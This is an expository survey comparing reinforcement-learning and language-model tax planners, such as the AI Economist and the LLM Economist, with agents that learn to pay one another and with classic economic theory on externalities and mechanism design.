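Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a one-step economy, where 100 workers each choose their hours once. The Saez formula's assumptions hold there, so its tax rates are known to be the best ones. The learned planner arrived at very similar rates, and welfare under them did not differ significantly from welfare under the formula's. Both did much better than a free market with no taxes or a stylized version of the 2018 US federal schedule, in which rates rise with income.

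In Gather-Trade-Build, the learned planner beat all three alternatives. These were its gains over the Saez formula on the main map, averaged over ten training runs:

| | Utilitarian welfare | Equality times productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 agents | 8% | 12% |
| 10 agents | 2% | 8.6% |

It achieved these gains even though high earners learned to shift income between years to reduce their taxes. On four other maps, water cut some of the ten agents off from the richer half of the world. The learned taxes came first on all four, although on one their lead over the US schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

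On equality times productivity, the US schedule often beat the Saez formula, especially with ten agents. In those cases, the learned tax's gain over the Saez formula overstates its gain over the best simple alternative. The size of the gain also changed between versions of the work. In the first, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported a 16% improvement over Saez on this measure, using an estimated elasticity in the formula.

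The learned schedule resembled neither benchmark. With four agents, its highest rates fell on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the neighboring brackets, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Low-skilled agents earned 9% more from trading than under the other schedules, and the most skilled agent transferred 46% more wealth to the rest. Zheng and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for the rates. The rates also changed with the map and the number of agents, but repeated runs in the same setting produced similar schedules, so the odd shape is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

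### Why the formula falls short

Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 with a standard method, training workers under various flat tax rates and measuring how total income changed. They then ran the Saez formula with many assumed elasticities and found that welfare was highest at around 3, which corresponds to workers being more than three times as sensitive to taxes as measured.

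Trade explains much of the mismatch. In the four-agent economy, only the most skilled builder earns enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, the builder buys less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes never reach that bracket. The Saez formula leaves out this loss because it assumes each worker's response to a tax affects only that worker's income. Using an inflated elasticity partly compensates by lowering taxes, but a single number can't represent which taxes hurt which sellers.

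The gains in the table are relative to the formula with its best elasticity, which the researchers chose separately for each setting and objective. This comparison is fairer than one using 0.87. The formula was still simplified to use the same elasticity at every income, because estimates for particular income levels were too noisy. The learned planner could set seven rates independently and change them every year. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare it with the best fixed set of seven rates, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires adapting the rates from year to year.

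### A less favorable replication

Yang and colleagues (2022) obtained a worse result from the same kind of learner. They were testing MetaGrad, their planner that learns by tracing how incentives change the agents' learning updates. For comparison, they built their own version of the AI Economist's learner from the published description and also ran the US schedule. They did not include the Saez formula. Their setup was much smaller:

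| | AI Economist, four agents | MetaGrad experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map | 25×25 | 15×15 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 100 |
| Steps per tax year | 100 | 10 |
| Training with taxes | about 1 billion steps | about 20 million steps |
| Runs per method | 10 | 4 |

Without staged training, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both alternatives. Incomes were less equal than under the US schedule, but agents gathered, traded and built more. Low-skilled agents also had higher incomes, before and after redistribution, because they sold more to the builders.

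The researchers repeated the experiment with workers that had first trained in an economy without taxes, and they raised the maximum tax rate gradually. MetaGrad again did better than the AI Economist's learner, and it beat the US schedule in three of four runs. In the other run, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. The AI Economist's learner reached high welfare early on but ended no better than the US schedule. It taxed the three lowest brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled worker gathered nothing.

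Yang and colleagues suggest that suddenly introducing a planner to workers used to a tax-free economy may do more harm than good. They add that the staged approach adds settings that are hard to tune. Short training is another possible cause, since their runs lasted about 20 million steps and Zheng and colleagues' planner had only begun to improve at around 30 million. Counted in tax years, the gap is smaller but still large, at 2 million compared with 10 million.

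The replication shows that the original result is hard to reproduce from a description of the method. It doesn't refute that result, because the economy, the code and the amount of training all differed. Zheng and colleagues had similar trouble themselves, since their planner failed when they changed the schedule for reducing randomness. A government couldn't look for settings that work by rerunning its economy, as researchers can with a simulation.

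The evidence for MetaGrad's taxes is also limited, because it comes from only four runs, one of which collapsed under staged training. MetaGrad's results also can't be compared with the gains of 8% and 12%, because they lack a Saez benchmark.

### Language models as tax planners

More recent planners use language models to propose new tax rates based on the results of earlier ones. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each worker had an occupation, an age and a set of attitudes based on US census data, and chose how many hours to work. The same model acted as the planner. Its prompt listed past tax rates and the resulting welfare, and the planner could change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points at a time.

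The model's weights never changed, but the planner still needed tax years long enough for the workers to adjust. It reached 65% of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 16 steps and 90% with 128 steps, and longer years brought no further gain. In a separate test, removing the prompt's instruction to settle on schedules that had worked cut the result from 85% to 63%.

In an economy with seven brackets, the planner's final schedule gave 93% more welfare than the US schedule, and the researchers' Saez benchmark gave 114% more. They could not estimate a single elasticity for these workers, so they produced this benchmark by trying changes to the planner's schedule and keeping the best. In a simpler economy with three brackets, they could apply the Saez formula itself, again starting from the planner's schedule, and the resulting schedule also beat the planner's. Their abstract says that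 the planner improves on Saez solutions, but the results support the weaker conclusion that a language model can find a good schedule quickly and may miss a better one nearby.

The 93% gain also depends on an unusual definition of utility. In the seven-bracket economy, the language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with its taxes, and a penalty reduced the utility of dissatisfied workers. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket would halve a worker's utility. Removing the penalty would then double that worker's utility, even if nobody produced or received an extra coin. A large part of the gain could therefore come from workers being judged satisfied with their taxes.

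In another variant, the workers elected a planner each year. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two. In a group of 100, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a planner with a good tax schedule happened to win and drifted when one with a poor schedule did.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) also had a language model set taxes, in a simulation of 50 households over 120 months. Their score was again equality times productivity, with productivity measured as average wealth. The model's taxes did about as well as the Saez and US schedules for the first 40 months and better after that. The free market came last throughout, with low productivity and unemployment above 10%, but in Gather-Trade-Build it always had the highest productivity. The two results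 conflict on whether taxes reduce output, a more basic question than which tax schedule is best.

### How strong is the case for learned taxes?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax schedules depends on how the researchers define welfare, and because the simulated workers can respond to taxes only in ways the simulation allows. For instance, they can work less or move income between years, but they can't hide income from the planner. A schedule that looks best in the simulation could do worse once people respond in ways the designers left out.

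Rawat also argues that in most of this literature, convergence means only that training has stopped changing the behavior. Economists usually define an equilibrium and then show that a solution reaches it, but Zheng and colleagues train the planner and the workers against each other without specifying which equilibrium the process should reach. Staged training has no theoretical justification either, although several groups have found that they need it. Zheng and colleagues' repeated runs produced similar tax schedules, which is some reassurance, but all those runs used the same training stages, so they can't show whether a different order would lead to a different result.

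Newer work simulates more taxpayers and reports much larger gains. Rawat describes a 2025 planner by Mi and colleagues that handles 1,000 households by having each one respond to the population as a whole instead of to every other household. In simulation, output per person under this planner was four times as high as under the Saez formula and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US schedule. No plausible tax reform would multiply a real economy's output by nineteen, so these gains probably reflect how the simulated economy behaves under the benchmark taxes more than what a learned planner could achieve elsewhere.

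None of the experiments with the AI Economist, MetaGrad's taxes, the LLM Economist or TaxAgent includes a peer-incentive condition. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti and colleagues, 2025), a review, notes that people in economic games will pay to punish defectors, but these simulated taxpayers cannot. The closest equivalent is the market in Gather-Trade-Build, where a builder that pays for wood gives another agent a reason to gather it. Agents can trade in that market under every tax schedule, including the untaxed free market, so the experiments measure what taxes add to trade but don't compare taxes with a system in which agents pay or penalize one another for their behavior.

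## How do agents learn to pay one another?

Rewards between agents take effect with the same delay as a planner's incentives. Yang and colleagues (2020) designed their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), around that delay. Each LIO agent has two neural networks that train separately. One is an ordinary policy, and the other is an incentive function that takes in the agent's observations and the others' latest actions and produces a reward for each other agent. These rewards range from zero to a cap of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so an LIO agent can reward others but can't penalize them.

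Each LIO agent works backward through the other agents' learning updates to find how its payments affected the next episode, as the 2022 planner MetaGrad does. MetaGrad evaluates that episode using all agents' extrinsic returns, whereas an LIO agent uses only its own.

### What the giver counts

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with both agents cooperating 25% of the time and a step size of 0.01. Agent 1 considers raising *c*, the amount it pays agent 2 for each act of cooperation. Its gradient is

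(effect of *c* on θ₂) × (effect of θ₂ on V₁) − α × (how often agent 1 pays)

where θ₂ sets agent 2's probability of cooperating, V₁ is agent 1's expected extrinsic reward, and α is the weight on the cost of giving. A planner that pays agent 2 has the same first factor but a different second one:

| | Planner | LIO agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of *c* on θ₂ | 0.01 × 0.1875 = 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
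| What agent 2's cooperation is worth | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Effect of θ₂ on the objective | 0.1875 × 2 = 0.375 | 0.1875 × 3 = 0.5625 |
| Gain from raising *c* by 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |

The planner subtracts the 1 that agent 2 gives up by cooperating. The giver ignores this loss, except that it has to offer more than 1 to change agent 2's behavior. A giver that weighs the payment against its own lasting gain will therefore pay up to 3.

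LIO only roughly approximates that comparison. At 25% cooperation, raising *c* by 1 costs the giver 0.25 in the current episode, over 200 times the 0.0011 it gains in the next. Paying can still be worthwhile, because a partner that learns to cooperate keeps doing so in later episodes, but LIO accounts for only one update. With the cost at full weight, the gradient in this example would push the payment to zero. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem, in which the cost starts shrinking the payments before either side has had time to learn what they do. They treated α as a sensitive setting and tuned it. In Escape Room, they kept the weight at 1 but trained the cost term separately, with a learning rate one-tenth as large.

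Neither party to a payment has any reason to consider its effect on a third agent. Suppose agents 1 and 3 each gain 3 when agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2's cost of cooperating rises from 1 to 4. Cooperation would raise welfare by 2, but agent 1 won't pay more than 3 and agent 2 won't accept less than 4. Agents may also make payments that reduce welfare. If agent 2's cost is only 1 but agent 3 loses 5 when agent 2 cooperates, agents 1 and 2 gain 2 between them, so the payment goes ahead even though welfare falls by 3.

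### How well LIO worked

Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients reach mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's probability of cooperating rises when its payment for cooperating exceeds its payment for defecting by more than 1. Each giver's update raises the payment for cooperating and lowers the payment for defecting at a constant rate, so the gap eventually passes 1. In 20 runs with gradients estimated from play, pairs of LIO agents came close to full cooperation and did about as well as LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent influences its partner's learning through its own moves rather than payments.

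Agents lost nothing by giving in either the proof or the experiment, and the cap let them give up to 3 for cooperation that was worth only 2 to them in Yang and colleagues' version of the game. The result therefore doesn't show that selfish agents find an amount that benefits both giver and recipient.

The Escape Room results are more convincing because the incentive function was penalized there for the rewards it gave. Over 20 runs for each group size, LIO agents approached the best possible total rewards of 9 with two agents and 8 with three. One agent went to the door while the rest pulled the lever. The agents at the lever received incentives for pulling it and almost none for other actions. By the end of training, the agent at the door received almost no incentives, since the others had no reason to give it any.

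These runs relied on access to the other agents' parameters. In a decentralized version, each agent fitted a model of the others' policies to their observed behavior and used it to simulate their next update. This version solved both games more slowly, and it still required each agent to know what the others observed and how much reward they received.

Yang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of adding a "give reward" action to ordinary policy-gradient agents. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run. Delayed feedback is the likely reason, although the rewards these agents gave away were also subtracted from the reward used to train them.

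Ordinary learning can be enough for agents to learn to pay one another if the offer comes before the recipient acts. In *History Matters* (2026), two agents take turns deciding whether to give up a small reward so that the other gains a large one. After 5,000 episodes, two ordinary Q-learners, which estimate the long-run value of each action, both refused to help. When the waiting agent could offer a fixed payment of 1 before the other chose, the pair learned to cooperate fully. Once the recipient has learned to respond to offers, the giver sees the effect of an offer in the next move. Such offers work only if the giver can be relied on to pay.

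In Cleanup, LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners and nearly as many as agents trained on the shared reward. The experiments used two agents, with five runs on each of two maps. One LIO agent learned to clean, while the other harvested almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Ordinary learners also cleaned, but then competed for the apples.

To find out what the harvester was rewarding, the researchers paired it with three scripted agents: one that cleaned, one that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one that only moved around in the river. For much of training, the harvester gave significantly more reward to the agent that cleaned than to the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. By then the partner it trained with nearly always hit the waste, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester had forgotten the difference.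 A learned reward rule can therefore become less accurate after it succeeds, because the failures it needs to recognize rarely occur anymore.

### Why each agent would rather let another pay

In all but one of these games, only one agent benefited from the payments. Two-agent Cleanup has one harvester, and in both main versions of Escape Room one agent leaves through the door. The exception is a larger Escape Room with five agents, where three must pull and the other two leave. LIO reached the best total there too, but each of those two gains 10 from the open door and could get all three pullers to pull by itself, with payments totaling a little over 3.

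Several beneficiaries create a new problem. Suppose agents A and B pick apples and agent C can clean. Cleaning costs C 1 and gives A and B 3 each, and a payment of 1.5 is enough to persuade C. The table shows what A and B end up with, A first:

| | B pays | B does not pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pays** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 3 |
| **A does not pay** | 3, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

Welfare is 5 if C cleans and 0 if it doesn't, whoever pays. But if B is going to pay, A earns 3 by keeping its money and 1.5 by paying. B is in the same position, and if each waits for the other to pay, nobody cleans. Leaving the payment to others is called second-order free-riding, to distinguish it from leaving the cleaning itself to others, which is first-order. The same problem arises with penalties. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, points out that a player who always cooperates can be a second-order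 free-rider if it never gives up some of its own payoff to punish defectors.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces how the cost of punishing defectors undoes cooperation among learning agents. In its main example, each of ten agents can pay 1 to add 3 to a common pool, defect by taking from the pool without contributing, or stay out for a fixed reward of 1. Some contributors also punish, paying 0.35 to fine each defector 2. A punisher therefore expects to earn less than a plain contributor, by 0.35 times the expected number of defectors among the other agents. As long as any of the others might defect, learning turns punishers into plain contributors. Defectors then take over, and are later replaced by agents that stay out.

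These learners don't anticipate how punishment will change defectors' behavior. LIO agents do. In Dong and colleagues' tests, with five runs per method, they learned to cooperate in Cleanup with three agents, but they too did less well in larger groups. When agents learned incentives by a simpler method, cooperation repeatedly rose and fell as some agents began to reward cleaners and others benefited without giving rewards. This happened even though giving a reward of 1 reduced the giver's own reward by only 0.1.

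The remedy adds a term to each agent's training that pushes agents that behave similarly in the game to pay others in similar ways. A harvester that pays nothing is therefore pushed to act more like the harvesters that pay. In five-agent Cleanup, the group settled into a pattern where three harvesters paid two cleaners. Agents trained without the term did worse than agents trained with any other method tested in the five- and ten-agent versions.

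The term favors whatever most similar agents already do, so it can also spread the habit of not paying. In the ten-agent example, it stabilizes punishment only once enough contributors punish. A bigger difficulty is that agents with this term are no longer purely selfish, so an owner whose agent free-rides successfully has no reason to install a term that makes it pay.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in a similar way. Each agent first learns which actions by others reduce its own reward most. It then fines those actions, more heavily when they do more harm and less often when earlier fines haven't reduced them. In one test, five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pool that is tripled and split equally. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6 of its own 1 and so loses 0.4. Contributing therefore becomes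 worthwhile if each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor more than 0.1. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when imposing a fine reduced the punisher's own reward by as much as 1.4.

A formula decides when these agents punish, and their policies choose only how to play the game. An agent pays for punishing others whether or not it contributes, so the cost doesn't affect its choice to contribute. The formula makes the fines dependable, but it also builds in the willingness to punish that selfish agents lack. The adaptive rule barely changed the group's reward from the Coin Game, which was 24.63 with the rule and 24.62 without it. That reward excludes the cost of fines, though, which the rule is meant to reduce.

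### Payments that keep up with changing rewards

A payment that works can stop working if the game's rewards change. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma grows fivefold, defecting gains an agent 5 instead of 1, and an LIO agent whose payments are capped at 3 can't offset that.

Methods with fixed payments are even more sensitive to the size of the payoffs. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, a mutual acknowledgment scheme called MATE. An agent whose situation has improved sends its neighbors a token of fixed value, and each neighbor answers with a positive or negative token depending on whether it is also doing well. MATE needs only local information and produced more cooperation than earlier peer incentives. But its usual token is worth 1, the smallest value that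 works with the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. If those payoffs were five times larger, the token would have to be worth at least 5.

Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, found that a token of 1 also failed in a version of the Coin Game with smaller rewards because it was too large. Agents cooperated less when their tokens had different values, even if each value worked well when both agents used it. MEDIATE therefore has each agent estimate a suitable value from its own expected returns, and the agents then agree on a common value without revealing their estimates. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange*, also replace the fixed token with an adaptive one, and their agents learned faster than MATE's in a four-agent test.

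DRIVE, from Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, does away with the token. Agents exchange differences between their rewards, which grow and shrink with the rewards themselves. Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting while agent 2 cooperates:

1. Agent 1 has done at least as well as it expected, so it reports its reward of 4. Agent 2 has done worse than it expected and reports nothing.
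2. Agent 2 subtracts that 4 from its own recent average, which is 0, and replies with −4.
3. Agent 1 adds the reply to its reward and ends with 0. Agent 2 subtracts it and ends with 4.

When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the exchange swaps their payoffs. Against a cooperator, an agent now earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If all payoffs grow fivefold, so do these numbers, and cooperating remains the better choice. DRIVE also gives victims a reason to respond, because responding raises their reward. In Dong and colleagues' example, a punisher only loses reward by punishing.

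With more than two agents, a defector loses only the largest difference that any neighbor reports, while each victim gains the difference it reported. If two victims each average 0 and the defector earns 4, the defector loses 4 and the victims gain 8 in total. The penalty doesn't weaken as the group grows, but the scheme is no longer revenue-neutral.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE with 20 runs per method in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. When rewards stayed constant, agents using DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the Coin Game and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways, including a steady rise to five times their original size and a decline to about 2% of it. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when an oscillating scale brought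 all rewards close to zero. LIO performed well under every change in the four-agent Coin Game but did much worse in the other games. MATE continued to perform well only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives at all.

DRIVE solves the problem of scale by fixing the payment rule in advance. Its agents learn how to play, but not whom to pay or how much, and the rule relies on them to report their rewards truthfully. The tests also changed every agent's rewards in the same way. If only one agent's rewards had grown, DRIVE would have taken reward from it even when both agents cooperated.

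### When equal treatment is unfair

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied that kind of asymmetry. Their agents don't pay one another. Instead, each agent's own reward includes a fairness term that lowers it when the agent's earnings differ from the others' or, in a second method, when the balance between its earnings and theirs departs from a target. Such terms assume that an agent that earns more must be behaving worse.

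One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and receives five extra years whatever happens. That prisoner's best outcome is five years, for betraying a partner who stays silent, which is still worse than the partner's worst outcome of three years. Comparing only their prison terms would therefore make the betrayer look like the victim.

In Harvest, Demir and colleagues gave five agents a reward of 1.5 for each apple and five others 0.5. With the first kind of fairness term, the low earners learned to stop moving. With the second, they used the beam that temporarily removes other agents mainly against the high earners, which narrowed the gap in rewards. The second term was meant to encourage cooperation, but it gave the low earners a reason to attack agents that might have been cooperating.

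The fix is to measure each agent's recent reward against its own range, from its lowest reward so far to its highest, before comparing agents. Each prisoner then scores 0.67 for mutual silence and 1 for betraying a silent partner. Demir and colleagues also gave a stronger fairness term to agents whose actions affect others more, with weights chosen by hand. Agents no longer had to observe everyone, because they could learn about distant agents through their neighbors. With these changes, both types of agent in Harvest cooperated, and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners. In the Coin Game, agents learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than with the original terms.

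The range comes from what an agent has experienced so far, so an agent that has never done well can appear to be near its best. A similar adjustment might help DRIVE, which compares raw rewards, but Demir and colleagues did not test it on payments between agents. LIO doesn't need the adjustment, because an LIO agent never compares its earnings with anyone else's. The agent pays another according to how much the other's behavior benefits it, regardless of how much the other earns.

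## What does economic theory say each arrangement can achieve?

The experiments described so far show the outcomes that particular learners reached in particular games. Economic theory describes the best outcome that any planner, or any group of agents that pay one another, could reach given what they know and which promises they can enforce. Most of these results assume that participants already understand the incentives they face, but two recent ones allow either the agents or the planner to be learning.

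### A tax equal to the harm

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting reduces the other agent's reward by 3, whatever the other agent does. Pigou's remedy is to charge the defector exactly that amount, which changes the payoffs to these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | −2, −2 |

In either case, an agent now earns 2 more by cooperating, which is also how much its cooperation raises welfare. Once both agents cooperate, neither pays the tax.

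Any fine above 1 would also produce cooperation here, but a planner who charges exactly 3 doesn't need to know what cooperation costs the agent. If cooperating cost the agent 2.5 instead of 1, it would still raise welfare, by 0.5, and a fine of 3 would bring it about while a fine of 1.5 would not. If cooperating cost 4, welfare would be higher when the agent defected. The agent would defect under a fine of 3, but a fine of 10 would make it cooperate wastefully. Friedman makes the same point about pollution in *The Swedes Get It Right*. A government that charges for emissions has to measure the damage they do, but not the cost of preventing them, because the steel company will compare that cost with the fee.

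Baumann and colleagues describe an unrestricted planner that could align interests in any game by paying each agent the sum of the others' rewards. This planner would need unlimited funds and knowledge of every agent's reward, and the main objections to central planning concern those two requirements.

### What the planner doesn't know

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no central authority can collect it all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner needs to know the size of the harm from defection, 3, which perhaps only the harmed agent knows. The learned planners avoided this problem because the experimenters let them read every agent's extrinsic reward. A planner dealing with separately owned agents might have to ask them about the harm, and a harmed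 agent would gain by exaggerating if that raised the fine without lowering its own reward.

Some payment rules make telling the truth each agent's best choice. Suppose agents A and B share a river that costs 5 to clean, and each privately knows what a clean river is worth to it. The planner asks both for their values and cleans the river if the reports add up to at least 5. It then charges each agent 5 minus the *other* agent's report. A's report can affect whether the river is cleaned, but not the price A pays. If B reports 4, A's price is 1, so A wants the river cleaned if its value is above 1. That is also when A's value and B's report add up to more than 5. A therefore has no reason to lie, provided it doesn't coordinate its report with B's.

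However, the charges don't cover the bill:

| A's value | B's value | Cleaned? | A pays | B pays | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The planner cannot close the gap exactly in every row by adding extra charges. To keep A and B honest, each one's extra charge can depend only on the other's report. Each report is either 2 or 4, so there are two possible charges for A and two for B. The first and last rows together use each of these four charges once, and so do the two middle rows, so the extra charges must have the same total in both pairs. But the shortfalls total 3 in one pair and 2 in the other.

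*Incentives in Public Decision-Making* (Green and Laffont, 1979) shows that if agents' values can be any numbers, rules of this kind are the only ones that always choose the efficient outcome and make honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others report. None of these rules always balances the budget, so a planner that has to ask agents for their values must accept some inefficiency, some dishonesty or an unbalanced budget.

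Economists have avoided this problem by requiring only that telling the truth be best on average, given what each agent believes about the others. A scheme that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979 meets this weaker requirement and balances the budget. But Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, notes that the scheme may leave one party worse off than if there were no agreement. The planner would then need the power to make that party participate.

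Hidden effort causes a similar budget problem. In the earlier example, four workers can each make something worth 10 coins at an effort cost of 3. If the planner sees only the group's total, it sees 40 coins when all four work and 30 when one stops. To keep every worker working, the planner must pay each of them at least 3 coins less when the total is 30 than when it is 40. The group would then receive at most 28 of the 30 coins, and the other 2 would have to be given to an outsider or destroyed. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that in general no way of sharing a team's whole output makes efficient effort an equilibrium. His solution includes an outsider who takes the money when the team falls short.

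A planner can be that outsider unless it is restricted to revenue-neutral incentives. The problem disappears if the planner can see each agent's actions, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a transfer of 1.5 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator supports cooperation with a balanced budget.

### Bargaining instead of taxes

Coase argued that the parties can often solve the problem themselves, whichever of them the law favors. If agents are free to defect, the potential victim will offer between 1 and 3 for cooperation, and the other agent will accept. If agents owe compensation for any harm they cause, a defector would pay 3 to gain 1, so it will cooperate. The legal rule determines who pays, but both rules lead to cooperation. If an agent gained 4 by defecting and its victim lost 3, both rules would lead to defection, which would then be efficient.

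No planner has to discover these numbers. Klibanoff and Morduch write in *Decentralization, Externalities and Efficiency* that economic and political decentralization share the advantage of using information that central authorities lack. Coase also denied that an externality is by itself a reason for a tax. In a passage quoted in *Coase on Externalities*, he lists other responses, such as doing nothing or making it easier for the parties to trade. He acknowledges in the same passage that when transactions are expensive, deals will not cover many of the effects of people's actions.

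Economists still disagree about how to state the Coase theorem. Sixty years after Coase's article, Medema (2020) calls a standard statement of it "rather problematic." He reports that some economists treat the theorem as the starting point for policy on externalities, while another restricts it to a "fairyland" without transaction costs. Most versions require clear legal rights, costless bargaining and enforceable agreements. Many also require each side to know what the other stands to gain or lose.

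Even two well-informed parties may struggle to agree. The agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a joint gain of 2 to divide, and each may hold out for most of it. Hovenkamp argues in *The Coase Theorem and Arthur Cecil Pigou* that Pigou understood the difficulties of two-party bargaining and that Coase overlooked them because of his faith in private deals.

### Letting each side name the price

Varian (1994) proposed a procedure that gives bargaining more structure, in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*. Suppose agent 1 dumps waste in a river, and each unit does agent 2 harm worth 3. Varian's compensation mechanism works as follows:

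1. Both agents name a price per unit of waste.
2. Agent 1 chooses how much to dump. For each unit, it pays the price that agent 2 named, while agent 2 receives the price that agent 1 named.
3. Agent 1 also pays a penalty if its price differs from agent 2's.

The penalty gives agent 1 a reason to match the price it expects agent 2 to name. If both name 2, agent 2 loses 1 on every unit, so it would rather name a higher price, which makes dumping more expensive for agent 1. If both name 4, agent 2 gains 1 on every unit and would rather name a lower price to encourage dumping. A price of 3 is the only one that neither wants to change. Agent 1 then pays a Pigovian tax, although the authority running the procedure never learns the size of the harm.

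At that price, agent 1 pays exactly what agent 2 receives, and there is no penalty. The mechanism is consistent with Green and Laffont's result because it assumes that the agents know each other's gains and losses and can work out how the other will respond. It also needs an authority to enforce the payments. Agents that had to find the right price by trial and error would often name different prices, and the budget would not balance when they did.

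### When free promises fail

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that letting well-informed agents promise each other payments, without a prescribed procedure, can fail even when the promises are binding and free to make. In the paper's model, all players simultaneously promise side payments that depend on the actions taken, see each other's promises, and then play the game.

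Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as what it could secure if it were the only one able to make promises. With two players, an outcome can last only if each gets at least its solo payoff. Otherwise, a player would do better by changing its promise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent acting alone does best by paying the other just over 1 to cooperate and then defecting. It receives 4 and pays about 1, for a solo payoff of 3. Mutual cooperation gives each agent exactly the 3 it needs. For example, the agents can sustain it by each promising to pay the other 2 for defecting while the other cooperates. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then both end with 2, so cooperating is better whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (2 instead of 1). Neither agent can gain by changing its promise, because paying for the other's cooperation and then defecting would earn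 it no more than 3.

Cooperation only just passes the test. If a lone defector's payoff rises from 4 to 5, the game is still a social dilemma, and mutual cooperation still gives the highest welfare, at 6. But an agent can now defect, pay the other about 1 to cooperate, and keep about 4. Both agents can't get that much, because no outcome gives a total of 8. If both had made promises that supported cooperation, either could gain by withdrawing its own and paying the other to cooperate while it defects. A planner could correct this version as easily as the original, with any fine above 2 for defecting.

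An agent that can promise payments can use them to support mutual cooperation, but it can also exploit its partner by making cooperation worthwhile for the partner alone. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who take turns making offers can sustain certain kinds of efficient outcome that players who make offers simultaneously cannot.

Jackson and Wilkie found that with three or more players, equilibria of the original game, such as mutual defection, can survive even when players can promise each other payments. Suppose each of three agents promises to pay 100 to each of the other two if it ever cooperates. These promises keep all three defecting, because an agent would have to offer another more than 200 to cooperate and would get only 100 back. With two agents, the promises would not have this effect, because the agent making the offer would get back the whole sum it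 had to offset.

### Bargaining or an uninformed official?

Jackson and Wilkie assume that players know everything about one another. Maskin uses a beekeeper and an apple-grower to explain what happens when they don't. The bees pollinate the grower's trees, so the grower would benefit if the beekeeper kept more bees, but the grower doesn't know what an extra bee would cost the beekeeper. If the grower offered to pay the full value of the benefit, the beekeeper would accept whenever the deal was worthwhile. But the grower would then gain nothing, so the grower offers less, and some worthwhile deals fail.

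Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, compared this kind of bargaining with decisions by a "bumbling bureaucrat," an official who has the power to decide but doesn't know the parties' private circumstances. He argued that the Coase theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely, because the claim that people who negotiate efficiently reach efficient outcomes is a tautology.

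A small example shows when each does better. Let agent 2's cost of cooperating be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 6, and let only agent 2 know it. Agent 1 knows how much it would gain from that cooperation, while the official knows only that the gain averages 3. The official fines defection 3 and lets agent 2 decide. Under bargaining, agent 1 makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its best offer is half its gain, since a higher one would succeed more often but leave agent 1 with less each time. The table shows the average increase in welfare when agent 1's gain is equally likely to be either of two amounts:

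| Agent 1's gain | Bargaining | Fine of 3 | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or 4 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 0 or 6 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

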